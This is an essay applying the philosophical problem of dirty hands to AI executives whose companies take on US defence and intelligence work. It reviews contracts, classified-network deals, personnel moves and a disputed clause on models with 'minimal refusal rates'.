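# AI executives, national-security work and the problem of dirty hands

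## Dirty hands, public mandates and accountability

The problem of dirty hands, in moral and political philosophy, concerns people, usually politicians, who do something seriously wrong because, all things considered, they ought to do it. For example, a leader might order a killing to stop a massacre. Some philosophers think that such a leader can choose correctly and still be guilty of a wrong. The idea goes back at least to Niccolò Machiavelli, who taught in the sixteenth century that a ruler must learn how not to be good. The name comes from Jean-Paul Sartre's play *Dirty Hands*, in which a Communist leader asks whether anybody can govern innocently.

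Most of this literature is about people in public office. But companies that build advanced AI now do defence and intelligence work for the US government, and their executives describe it as a national-security necessity. If a defence minister said that some dangerous or harmful step was necessary for the country's safety, many people would reluctantly accept it as a tragic choice that came with the job. Whether they should accept the same claim from an AI executive depends on what justifies accepting it from the minister.

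### Walzer's two politicians

The modern debate starts from *Political Action* (1973), an article by the American political theorist Michael Walzer that criticizes both absolutism and utilitarianism. Absolutists hold that certain acts, such as torture, are wrong whatever the consequences. Utilitarians hold that the right act is whichever one has the best consequences. Either way, a politician who follows the theory ends up with clean hands. Walzer had the French war in Algeria in mind, and in an interview quoted in Nick and de Wijze's survey of the field, *50 Years of Dirty Hands* (2023), he recalled thinking that philosophers of both kinds had made things too easy for themselves.

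In his first case, a decent candidate can win an important election only by making a deal with a dishonest ward boss, who wants the contracts for building schools over the next four years. The candidate hates the idea. His supporters back him because he has such scruples, but they hope he will make the deal. In the second, much worse case, a politician wins office on a promise to end a colonial war and flies to the colony to negotiate. There he learns that a captured rebel leader probably knows where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings, set to go off within twenty-four hours. Although he believes torture is always wrong, and said so angrily in his campaign, he orders the man tortured.

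Walzer thinks that both men may have done the right thing and that both are now guilty, which means more than feeling bad. The second politician has committed a moral crime, and his willingness to admit it and bear the guilt is the only evidence he can give that he is still a good man.

An absolutist would have told the politician to refuse. Walzer grants that refusing would have kept him innocent, but the people in the apartment buildings were relying on him, and his office made him responsible for what happened to them. Walzer thinks few people would want to live under leaders who always chose their own innocence.

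Walzer also responds to utilitarian arguments. One is that a leader who weighs the consequences carefully has done right, and can at worst be guilty of a miscalculation. Walzer answers that nobody makes moral decisions in such isolation, because people share rules and have to explain themselves to one another when they break them. A utilitarian might say that these are only rules of thumb that sum up what has worked before. Walzer points out that people who break a serious moral rule for good reasons are rarely proud of it, and they defend themselves as though the rule still applied. Another argument, which Walzer takes from the philosopher R. M. Hare, is that guilt is useful because people who dread it will not break rules too quickly. Walzer replies that a leader who came to see his guilt as only a useful habit would have no reason to go on feeling it.

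Walzer illustrates the difference with a firing squad in which some of the rifles hold blanks, so that no soldier knows whether he killed. If a soldier thinks the execution is rightful, the blanks spare him guilt he doesn't deserve. Another soldier might believe the prisoner is innocent but take part anyway for some overriding reason. Walzer says that if the blanks comfort this soldier, he never seriously believed the prisoner was innocent.

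### Three marks of the politician

Why politicians? Other people in an open society hustle and lie too, and Walzer's word for these others is "entrepreneurs". He gives three reasons for singling the politician out:

1. The politician acts on other people's behalf and in their name. An entrepreneur caters to their interests, whereas a politician claims to pursue purposes that belong to everyone together. He also serves himself, since success brings him power and glory, and this makes people suspect the claim.
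2. The politician rules over other people, and enjoys it. He taxes them, licenses them, forbids and permits, and takes chances for their greater good that put some of them in danger.
3. The politician uses violence and the threat of violence, against foreign nations and against his own citizens.

Walzer introduces these marks as conventional wisdom that he neither endorses nor pretends to disbelieve, but near the end he returns to them in his own voice as the reasons why the dilemma is most dramatic in politics. They explain why politicians so often face it, but they are not requirements for facing it. He allows in passing that people can get dirty hands in private life as well, and Zaibert (2023), in *The Non-Political Foundations of the Problem of Dirty Hands*, takes that point further. Still, the first mark distinguishes politicians from people in business, which matters for a business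 executive who wants to borrow the politician's defence.

Walzer also stresses that both of his politicians have, in an important sense, chosen to face the dilemma. By deciding to run, the candidate made a commitment to everyone who thought the election important, and he cannot now complain that winning is dirty work. Walzer thinks the rest of us probably have a right to avoid, if we can, positions in which we might have to do terrible things, and he compares it to the legal right not to incriminate oneself. Good people will not hurry to give up this right, though some have reasons to, and the wish to do good in politics may be one of them.

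An executive who seeks military work has chosen it, as a candidate chooses to run for office. It is less clear that he has made the same sort of commitment, or made it to the same people. Walzer had no reason to consider the executive's case.

### What the plea admits

Pleas of necessity come in several kinds that sound alike. Suppose an executive lets the armed forces use a targeting model before her engineers have finished testing it, and strikes that rely on it kill civilians. If she says that officials misled her about how they would use the model, she is offering an excuse, because she concedes that the release was wrong but disputes how much of the blame is hers. If she says that any delay would have cost more lives, so nobody has grounds to reproach her, she is offering a justification. If she wanted the revenue and came up with a patriotic reason afterwards, she has committed an ordinary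 wrong, and calling it "dirty hands" makes it sound better than it was.

The dirty-hands plea is stranger than any of these, because she would be saying both that the release was right on balance and that she wronged the people who died.

Walzer takes the distinction between excuse and justification from the philosopher J. L. Austin, for whom an excuse typically admits fault and a justification typically denies it. He finds both in Hamlet's remark that he must be cruel only to be kind, since the cruelty is real and so is the kindness it serves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* finds Walzer hesitant about which of the two he means, and notes that Tamar Meisels, writing on terrorism and torture, accepts dirty hands only as grounds for an excuse. The entry seems right to respond that her reading makes the subject much less interesting, because everyone already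 agrees that people sometimes do wrong under pressure that lessens the blame.

An executive who pleads dirty hands admits a wrong and invites the question of what she will do about it. If she says only that a step was necessary, she is justifying it rather than pleading dirty hands, however grave her tone.

### The wrong that is left over

She would be conceding what philosophers call a moral remainder, the wrong that is left after a justified choice and that the person who made the choice must acknowledge. Walzer's example of the tortured prisoner shows why someone might believe in moral remainders. Walzer says that even if the prisoner helped plant the bombs and deserves punishment, he does not deserve torture. Finding the bombs in time does not change what the interrogators did to him. De Wijze's *Political Accountability and Moral Pollution* makes the point using the legal philosopher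 John Gardner's claim that a justification for a wrong does not cancel the reasons against it.

Stephen de Wijze, a political philosopher at Manchester, has tried to describe what a decent person would feel in this position. Plain regret is too weak, because any bystander can feel it. Bernard Williams's "agent-regret" doesn't fit either, because it is what people feel when they have caused something terrible without doing moral wrong, and the torturer did do wrong. Remorse is too strong, since it implies that the act had no justification. In *Tragic-Remorse*, de Wijze (2005) therefore proposes a fourth emotion, tragic remorse, which combines remorse for the violation with a recognition of the circumstances that made it necessary. As he and Nick describe it, a person who feels tragic remorse is also moved to justify herself to the people concerned and to repair what harm she can.

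De Wijze adds the condition that the dirt must come from immoral circumstances other people have created, so that the good politician is responding to someone else's evil. Many dirty-hands theorists reject this condition. Christina Nick finds it too narrow and requires only that the act violate a core moral value. An executive who points to a hostile foreign power is appealing to something like de Wijze's condition.

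Feeling the right thing is not enough. Walzer criticizes the "suffering servant" he finds in Max Weber's 1919 lecture on politics as a vocation, a leader who lies, sends people to their deaths, and lets it be known how heavy his heart is. The servant decides for himself how much he should suffer for what he has done, and nobody else can check whether he does. Walzer suspects such men of masochism, hypocrisy or both, a suspicion that is often but not always wrong.

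Walzer prefers the example of the terrorists in Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, who kill and then accept execution for it. He does not want politicians to die, but he likes the analogy with civil disobedience, in which a person breaks a rule for good reasons and then accepts the penalty. A politician with dirty hands has committed "a determinate crime" and should accept a determinate penalty, after which his hands are as clean as they can be. Walzer admits that, outside the confessional, there is nobody to impose this penalty on officials who break moral rules for reasons of state, although states do punish people who break the law for moral reasons.

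Other philosophers doubt that anyone should punish politicians for dirty hands. Nick and de Wijze describe the debate. Neil Levy argues that people can be blamed only if they had a real chance to act morally, which a genuine dirty-hands case rules out. Meisels thinks it is wrong to punish people for doing what we would have wanted them to do. De Wijze believes that punishment may be defensible, but he concedes that the usual grounds (deterring others, giving wrongdoers what they deserve, expressing condemnation) do not fit someone who chose correctly, and he has looked for other grounds. Cristina Roadevin would replace punishment with a "no-fault forgiveness" that condemns the act and credits the motive. Peter Digeser distrusts forgiveness here because it would make it too easy for politicians to pass off immoral acts as necessary. He recommends that citizens keep a suspicious distance from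 the government instead.

Levy's argument looks weaker given that Walzer's politicians chose their position. They may have had no clean option when faced with the bombs, but they had one when they decided whether to stand for office. That choice makes it harder to treat the dilemma as something that merely happened to them, though it does not show that they deserve punishment.

### Can an act be both right and wrong?

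The most common objection to the idea of dirty hands is that it is contradictory. If ordering the torture was right, all things considered, then it was not wrong, and a leader who thinks he did wrong is confused. Kai Nielsen argues that the leader rightly chose the lesser of two evils and, though he will feel guilty, is not guilty. An absolutist also avoids the contradiction, but by denying that the torture was ever right.

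*Dirty Hands Defended* (Eggert 2023) gives the clearest reply. Eggert distinguishes what a person ought to do, all things considered, from whether she wrongs somebody by doing it. The objection treats these as one question. A permissible act can still breach a duty to a particular person, who keeps a claim to acknowledgement and perhaps to compensation. One of Eggert's opening examples is Wolfgang Daschner, the deputy police chief of Frankfurt, who in September 2002 ordered subordinates to threaten a kidnapper, Magnus Gäfgen, with torture because he would not say where he had hidden an eleven-year-old boy. On Eggert's distinction, Daschner may have been right to order the threat and still have wronged Gäfgen by it, provided that Gäfgen had not forfeited his right against such treatment.

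A sceptic can respond that dirty hands is only the familiar weighing of one duty against another, followed by regret. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry raises a version of this objection. On W. D. Ross's view, a person does no wrong by breaking a duty that is outweighed by another, and if dirty hands amounts to no more than that, it is not a distinctive moral problem. Eggert's answer has to rest on the duties of repair. If the leader owes the prisoner something afterwards because of what he did to him, then the case involves more than weighing duties.

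That seems a real difference, though it will not persuade someone who thinks that compensation can be due when no wrong has occurred. In *Are 'Dirty Hands' Possible?*, De Wijze (2022) says that he has no conclusive argument, only reasonable doubts about the critics' assumptions, and he offers people's experience of such choices as a tie-breaker. If the sceptics are right, neither executives nor ministers can plead dirty hands, and everyone is back to asking whether a given act was right.

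### Two models and a higher bar

Even defenders of the idea of dirty hands do not all mean the same thing by it. De Wijze distinguishes two models, which have different implications for people outside government.

On the Machiavellian model, the clash is between a public role and private virtue. Someone who takes responsibility for a political community acquires duties that a good private person would avoid, and doing the job well puts their own goodness at risk. Followers of this model, including Bernard Williams and Stuart Hampshire, hold that politics has its own demands. On the Walzerian model, the clash is within ethics itself, between principles that protect individuals and the consequences of keeping to them. Politicians face that clash often and at high stakes, but people without public office can face it too. An executive who relies on the Machiavellian model therefore first has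 to show that she holds the relevant kind of public role. On the Walzerian model, she could have dirty hands simply as a person with an awful choice, and her company's relation to the state would matter for other reasons.

Roles usually get their authority from ordinary morality, which overrides them in an emergency. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry illustrates this with the Tarasoff case, in which a counsellor at the University of California learned that a client planned to kill a young woman, who was later murdered. A court held that he should have warned her or her family as well as telling the police, despite his duty of confidentiality. The Machiavellian model of dirty hands reverses this order and lets the role override the deeper moral rule. This is a weakness because the reversal is plausible for politicians only if political leadership is quite exceptional, and applying it to a chief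 executive would take a further argument.

Walzer later set a much stricter standard. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) he argued that the British bombing of German cities, which deliberately killed civilians, was defensible early in the Second World War because a Nazi victory was close and would have been an immeasurable disaster. He called this a supreme emergency. He considered the bombing immoral once the danger had receded, roughly after 1941, and he judged the atomic attacks on Japan immoral too. By 2004 he was writing that dirty hands are not permissible when anything less than the survival of the community is at stake, which would rule out the deal with the ward boss over school contracts.

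Readers disagree about how much of Walzer's 1973 view survives in his later work. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes a dramatic shift, after which only something like supreme emergency justifies dirty hands. But when de Wijze interviewed him for the special issue that he and Nick introduce, Walzer agreed that the threshold is lower in civilian life than in war, while insisting that the issue is of the same sort. He sets the threshold higher in war because so many innocent people die there. The interview is the better guide to what he thinks.

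Military uses of AI would have to meet the higher bar, at least where the harm is the killing of civilians. "National security" covers the threat of conquest, but also losing ground to a rival or lacking a capability the armed forces want. Most of what the term covers is far less serious than the collapse of a community. The entry also criticizes Walzer for failing to distinguish clearly between the physical survival of a people and the survival of its way of life, which is a much weaker reason for killing.

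It also requires anyone who pleads necessity to try to change the circumstances that forced the terrible choice, so that the choice does not recur. Those circumstances are seldom permanent, and the plea is unconvincing from someone who does not try. A politician who keeps an unjust war going for a while because it is the only way to end it should also be changing the policies that started it.

### Mandate and accountability

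Walzer's politician claims to act in other people's name. That claim would be valid if he had a public mandate, meaning a right that a political community gives, through its institutions, to act in its name within stated limits. Elected ministers and judges have such a mandate.

Some philosophers think that a democratic mandate extends to acts that dirty a politician's hands. Martin Hollis wrote that politicians' authority ultimately comes from citizens, so when politicians' hands get dirty, citizens' hands do too. Dennis Thompson goes further and says that politicians act with citizens' consent and on their principles. De Wijze considers citizens accessories, less guilty than the leader but still liable to help pay for reparations.

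The Stanford Encyclopedia entry objects that none of this follows from giving someone a job. A creditor who hires a debt collector has not authorised him to torture the debtor, even if nothing else will get the money back. Political stakes are sometimes higher, but dirty-hands acts are often illegal, or contrary to what the leader promised voters, and it is odd to say that citizens consented to them. The objection is strong even when applied only to governments, because a minister with a valid mandate to govern may still have had no mandate for the particular act. Similarly, an executive who could show that the government had properly authorised her company's work would still have to show that it had authorised the particular step that did the harm.

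A mandate settles who may act, while accountability concerns what happens afterwards. People use the word "accountability" for almost anything good about government. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a paper about the European Union, narrows it to a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is the person or organisation whose conduct is in question. The forum is whoever can call on the actor to explain, such as a superior, a minister, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office.

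For the actor to be accountable to the forum, it must be obliged to tell the forum what it did, and to explain and justify it. The forum must be able to ask questions, including whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate, and to pass judgement. The actor must also face possible consequences, which may be formal, such as a fine or a prosecution, or informal, such as a ruined reputation or pressure to resign. A forum that looks into the matter and approves has still held the actor to account, because the possibility of consequences is enough.

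By this standard, much of what is called accountability does not qualify. Transparency gives a forum information to examine, but publishing documents does not mean that anyone in particular will scrutinise them. Consulting people beforehand is participation, which Bovens keeps separate because accountability concerns past conduct.

The problem of dirty hands strains public accountability. Richard Bellamy has argued that politicians who do wrong for good reasons should wear "clean gloves", hiding the wrong from the public so that citizens do not lose faith in democracy. Nick and de Wijze point out that this violates a second important value, because it prevents citizens from holding the politician to account. Thompson says such politicians have "doubly dirty hands". Walzer worried in 1973 that there was no one to punish guilty politicians, and if they followed Bellamy's advice, the public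 could not judge them either.

Under Bovens's definition, a private firm can be an actor as easily as an official can, and the forum need not be the body that gave the actor its authority. Courts, for example, call to account many people they never appointed. The obligation to answer can also be informal or self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit. But an account does not qualify if the actor gives it to nobody in particular, on terms of its own choosing, with no one in a position to ask further questions.

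## What ties the AI laboratories to the US government

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses of its models. In November 2026 the company hired a former Secretary of the Army. Between those dates, OpenAI and its main rivals agreed to supply the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since 2025), first with prototypes and then with models for its classified networks. An AI executive who says she acts for the public, or answers to it, is relying on arrangements like these. They differ a good deal in what a company must do and what it gets in return.

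### From a ban to classified networks

The Pentagon had its own reasons for courting Silicon Valley. *The rise of the military-technology complex* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) starts the story with a dinner in 1993. Afterwards William Perry, then deputy defence secretary, warned some two dozen executives of leading defence contractors that budgets would shrink and some of their firms would not survive. The mergers that followed left a handful of very large suppliers, and people who think the Pentagon lost its spirit of innovation often date the loss to that evening.

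Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it was the first AI laboratory on the government's classified networks. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis Harris and Cho wrote for Congress, dates that claim to June 2024, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), repeated it in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. On 7 November 2024 Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Palantir, a data-analysis firm with a large defence business, announced that they would offer Claude to intelligence and defence agencies. Maginative's *Anthropic, Palantir, and AWS Partner to Bring Claude AI Models* reported that this put Claude inside Palantir's platform at Impact Level 6, a Pentagon security tier for classified information. According to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*, most of Claude's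 classified use later ran through Palantir's Maven platform, so Anthropic reached many of its military users through another contractor.

Three days before that announcement, Meta gave US defence and national-security agencies and their contractors permission to use its Llama models. Anyone could already download the models, but Meta's terms had forbidden military use. Meta has little way of monitoring how the agencies use them.

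Much of the military's work with generative AI in late 2024 consisted of small projects and tests, Fortune (2024) reported, and a lot of it was office work that any large organisation might automate. That December, OpenAI partnered with Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, to combine its models with Anduril's data on hostile drones.

Google ruled out weapons work in 2018, after employees protested against its part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. It dropped the pledge from its published AI principles on 4 February 2025, along with a promise about surveillance.

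On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced larger contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, each worth up to $200 million. The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a multi-step task largely by itself, and the CDAO called its approach "commercial-first". OpenAI's award seems to have been made a month earlier. The Pentagon had already included it in its daily list of contracts, as TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security* reported at the time, and the procurement database HigherGov gives 15 June 2026 as the original end date of the one-year agreement.

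Early in 2026 the Pentagon moved to put these companies' models on its classified networks. Anthropic refused to sign without contractual bans on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the talks collapsed. OpenAI reached an agreement on 27 February and explained its decision the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed".

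On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies covering classified networks. The companies were OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX (which by then included xAI), Reflection (a start-up that had not yet released a model) and Oracle, which joined later that day, according to Breaking Defense (2026). OpenAI told the Los Angeles Times that its listing referred to its February deal (*Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon*, 2026). A Pentagon official told the newspaper that some of the companies had active contracts and that others had only an agreement, with a formal contract to follow.

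| Date | Company | Step |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI | Removes its ban on "military and warfare" uses |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | Claims to be first on classified US networks |
| 13 June 2024 | OpenAI | Names Paul Nakasone, former head of the National Security Agency, to its board |
| 4 November 2024 | Meta | Opens Llama to US defence and national-security users |
| 7 November 2024 | Anthropic | Offers Claude to intelligence and defence agencies with Palantir and Amazon |
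| December 2024 | OpenAI | Partners with Anduril on defence against drones |
| 4 February 2025 | Google | Drops its pledge not to work on weapons |
| 5 June 2025 | Anthropic | Announces Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security agencies |
| 13 June 2025 | Palantir, Meta, OpenAI, Thinking Machines Lab | The Army commissions four current or former technology executives as reserve officers |
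| 14 July 2025 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI | Pentagon announces contracts of up to $200 million each |
| 27 February 2026 | OpenAI | Agrees to deploy its models on classified networks |
| 1 May 2026 | xAI (through SpaceX), Google and six others | Pentagon announces agreements for classified networks |
| 2 November 2026 | OpenAI | Announces that it has hired former Army Secretary Dan Driscoll |

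### Small sums, wide use

The $200 million figure is a ceiling, and the traceable payments are much smaller. TechSpot reported that OpenAI would receive $2 million immediately. HigherGov records that the Pentagon has since extended the agreement by a year and raised its potential value by one dollar, to $1,999,999. The independent journalist Poulson found in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that the largest public federal payment to the company was a separate $3.5 million contract with the military's cyberwarfare command. Readers need a government login to see that contract.

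Harris and Cho found a single award to Anthropic on the government's public spending site, $18,960 from the State Department. They also compare the Pentagon contract with the company's run-rate revenue (annual revenue projected from current sales), which passed $47 billion in May 2026. The whole $200 million would be less than half of one per cent of that. The sums so far make it less likely that the largest laboratories took the work for the revenue and found the patriotic reason afterwards. However, a company might take a small contract in the hope of a large one, and the annual defence budget is close to a trillion dollars. The Pentagon also did not disclose what it would pay any of the eight companies it named in May.

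Use has grown faster than the published sums. The War Department claimed in *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, its press release on the eight deals, that more than 1.3 million of its personnel had used its AI platform, GenAI.mil, within five months. Most of that use is presumably paperwork, but in March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command had used Anthropic's model in the bombardment of Iran, including to identify targets.

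Outsiders know little about these ties. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, complains that the military discloses so little about its AI that the public and Congress lack even basic information about which systems the Pentagon is adopting. Senator Warren's office (2026) criticised the Pentagon in a letter of 2 July for not telling Congress and the public how it uses the companies' tools.

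### What the contracts ask for

The best evidence about the agreements is more than 400 pages of paperwork on the four 2025 contracts and their amendments. The news site The Intercept obtained it by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (8 September 2026) describes the documents, many pages of which the government had blacked out. The Intercept discloses that it is also suing OpenAI over copyright.

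The companies agreed to build prototypes that would improve "military advantage" or military decision-making, in fields that included warfighting, intelligence and logistics. A supplier of office software might sign something similar, but all four agreements also contain an unusual provision for two-way information sharing between the companies and the government.

The companies give the Pentagon access to their best models, feedback on its plans for adopting AI, and briefings on how their models perform and where they expect the technology to go. Google's agreement also requires it to inform the Pentagon's strategy on advanced AI and report on how adversaries use AI, in both classified and open settings. In return, the companies may receive test data drawn from military uses, briefings on military operations and threats, and plans for future adoption. Engineers and policy experts from all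 four companies also take part in tabletop exercises, where participants talk through simulations of real situations.

The Pentagon also bought "risk forecasting" from the laboratories because it expects them to see new AI developments first, which is probably right. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the companies' forecasts have had little evidence behind them and tend to stress risks that suit the companies, such as a supposed arms race. She would prefer independent assessors, because a company reporting on the dangers of its own products has a conflict of interest.

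Her objection applies more strongly to the briefings on adversaries. A laboratory that tells the Pentagon what rival powers are doing with AI helps describe the threat that justifies buying from laboratories. The briefings may be accurate, but few outsiders could check them.

OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026 goes further by placing company engineers with the military to help government staff install and use its system. The government may send these engineers to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations around the world. The amendment also has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full.

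The Intercept found no such section in the documents it received on Google and xAI. It was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts, which may contain one.

Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI and military conflict, told The Intercept that the documents show a closer integration than anyone had understood and cast doubt on the limits the companies say they have placed on military use. Her first claim is well supported, but the second is harder to judge from redacted documents, because a company can work very closely with the military and still enforce a limit.

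### "Minimal refusal rates"

One disputed clause concerns how often a model should refuse requests. Commercial models refuse some on safety grounds, and The Intercept found that the consumer version of ChatGPT would not help it rank targets for drone strikes.

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a version of OpenAI's contract numbered P00003 lists "OpenAI Mission Models" among the items the company was to deliver. The definition covers models designed for national-security uses that "have minimal refusal rates". The article also reports that a separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003.

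OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans said that The Intercept appeared to have an earlier draft from the Pentagon, that the company had rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract does not contain it. A Pentagon spokesman said that no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase.

A Justice Department lawyer gave The Intercept conflicting answers about whether the document was final. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. When it asked about this one, the lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told it to disregard that answer. Some days after that, the lawyer wrote that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date. The amendment of 27 February has a section under the same heading, but the government blacked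 out its text.

The Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse, but no one has shown that OpenAI promised one. Neither party has published the signed page, which would settle the question.

Even a signed clause would leave open what the Pentagon wanted the model to stop refusing. The Washington Times (2025) reported that when Anthropic introduced its Claude Gov models in June 2025, it advertised that they refuse less when handling classified material. An intelligence analyst can hardly use a model that refuses to handle secret documents. According to Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic launches Claude Gov models for national security*, Anthropic also said that it had built the models on feedback from government customers and put them through the same safety tests as its others. Khlaaf thinks "minimal refusal" probably means few safeguards or none. OpenAI says that it does not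 supply the Pentagon with models with their "guardrails off". Lower refusal rates are compatible with either account, and it matters a great deal whether the model has stopped refusing to summarise a secret cable or to pick a target.

### The people who move

In June 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone to its board, and he also joined its new safety and security committee (Axios, *OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board*, 2024). Nakasone, a retired Army general, had run both the National Security Agency and Cyber Command until earlier that year. OpenAI said it wanted protection against "increasingly sophisticated bad actors" (Fortune, 2024). That is a sensible reason to want a cyberwarfare commander, since foreign spies have a strong incentive to steal a leading model. Responsible Statecraft, a magazine critical of US military policy, argued that the company was using safety worries to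 push through an appointment that deserved more scrutiny.

Others followed him from government. By June 2025 Katrina Mulligan, a veteran of the defence and intelligence agencies, was running OpenAI's federal partnerships, and she told an audience that she had projects under way with the Pentagon, the spy agencies, the national laboratories and defence industry, according to The Washington Times (2025). A year later the company hired Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported that he would lead a new team working on policy and the company's internal governance. Some of these moves have little to do with selling to the military, such as that of Paul Christiano, who went from the Commerce Department's AI standards centre to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, where he works on safety and security.

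Driscoll's move has drawn more suspicion. He resigned as Army Secretary in September 2026, after reported clashes with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and two months later became OpenAI's senior counsellor for national security modernisation. In office he had pressed the Pentagon to buy commercial software, which OpenAI sells, instead of custom-built systems (Rogelberg, 2026, *OpenAI's hire of former Pentagon official Dan Driscoll is part of 'trend'*). Gwanhoo Lee of American University told Rogelberg that the hire continues a pattern of recruiting senior officials to strengthen the company's business with government, and that it could raise concerns about conflicts of interest. Nothing public suggests that Driscoll favoured OpenAI while in office. The worry is that officials still serving, who can see where their predecessors end up, might favour companies that could later hire them.

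Technology executives have also moved towards the state without leaving their companies. On 13 June 2025 the Army swore in four of them as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve:

- Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer
- Andrew Bosworth, who has the same job at Meta
- Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer
- Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's research chief and by then an adviser to Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company

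The Army named their unit Detachment 201 and described them as part-time senior advisers who would help it adopt new technology faster. Press reports at the time put the commitment at about 120 hours a year and said the four would stay out of matters involving their employers. Driscoll, who headed the Army when it commissioned Weil, now works for the company that employed Weil then.

### How the executives explain themselves

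Nearly all the leaders of these companies appeal to the rivalry between democracies and dictatorships. Amodei, who puts it most strongly, considers it of "existential importance" that the United States and other democracies use AI to defend themselves and defeat their autocratic rivals, and he gives this as the reason Anthropic sought out national-security work. He published this on 26 February 2026, during Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, so he had some reason to stress his loyalty. But Anthropic had been doing classified work long before the quarrel.

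Altman made a similar case in the Washington Post in July 2024, describing a contest between a democratic vision of AI, led by the United States and its allies, and an authoritarian one. When OpenAI hired Driscoll, Altman spoke of spreading "democratic AI" to other countries. In its post on the February agreement, the company made the more practical argument that the US military "absolutely needs" strong models because potential adversaries are building AI into their own systems. The company also said that it wanted to calm relations between the Pentagon and the laboratories, and that AI companies should work closely with the democratic process because their technology will bring new risks.

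Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika defended Google's change of policy in a joint post in February 2025. They wrote that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued in November 2024 that the wider democratic world would benefit if American open models won out over Chinese ones. That argument also favours Meta's way of releasing models.

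The government attributes the same reason to the companies. In its May 2026 release, the Pentagon wrote that it and the eight firms share "the conviction that American leadership in AI is indispensable to national security". Not everyone at those firms agrees. That same week, hundreds of Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work because they feared inhumane or extremely harmful uses that secrecy might keep them from hearing about.

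In these statements, the executives justify the work as right and never say that it also wrongs someone to whom they will owe something afterwards. Altman's "definitely rushed" is the nearest thing to an admission, and it concerns the timing. The word "existential" is not a confession of dirty hands. Amodei's phrase comes close to Walzer's language of supreme emergency, but much of what the military does with these models, such as processing data and managing logistics, would continue even if nobody's survival were at stake.

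Altman and Amodei took their case beyond Washington on 23 September 2026, when they briefed the UN Security Council. The Associated Press reported that the heads of AI firms warned the Council of the risks of AI. Guests who brief the Council have no vote and represent no government, but it is still striking that two company executives addressed international security in a forum where states usually speak, in a year when both had also negotiated terms with the Pentagon.

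### How much public power changes hands

Of the ties between the laboratories and the government, selling a product gives a company the least authority. When Nvidia lets the Pentagon use its Nemotron models, or Meta lets contractors build on Llama, officials decide how to use the software and the company gains no authority over anyone. Like any supplier, it can decline to sell.

A company that adapts a model for the military gains some power over how it is used. Its engineers influence which requests the model will refuse, and once officers depend on the model, those choices affect what the officers can easily do. Khlaaf finds it worrying that private corporations make decisions in warfare that properly belong to the state, whether through targeting recommendations or through guardrails, loose or strict. The companies' power is limited because the military can use other suppliers. After the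 break with Anthropic, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that he wanted more suppliers and that guardrails are negotiable with each of them.

Engineers inside a combatant command have no authority to give orders, but someone who understands a system better than the officers using it can affect their decisions. OpenAI presents its security-cleared staff as a safeguard because they are in a position to notice misuse, and they may well be one. Either way, they work for a company while serving inside a military chain of command, and the company and the military could have different aims.

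Of the ties between the laboratories and the state, only the commission confers public office. An Army Reserve officer swears an oath, holds a rank, takes orders and, while on duty, is subject to military law. The commission gives an executive the clearest public authority of any of these ties, but it is also the narrowest, because it applies only to the individual and for roughly three working weeks a year. Weil's commission gave OpenAI no public authority, so Altman could not cite it to defend a company decision.

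Advising on policy carries no formal power, but it may have the widest effect. Nakasone, Driscoll and Ball kept their knowledge of how officials think after they left government and gave up their public authority. The contracts that four companies signed in 2025 give them a role in informing the Pentagon's strategy. OpenAI also expects to join a working group that the Pentagon plans to convene, in which leaders of the laboratories and cloud companies will discuss new AI capabilities, privacy and national security with Pentagon officials. Officials can ignore this advice, but that is difficult when the advisers know the technology better. If the Pentagon changed its plans because of what Google told it about an adversary's AI, the decision would still be the Pentagon's, but a citizen who asked why might find that the briefing was classified.

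## The case that government work gives executives a public mandate

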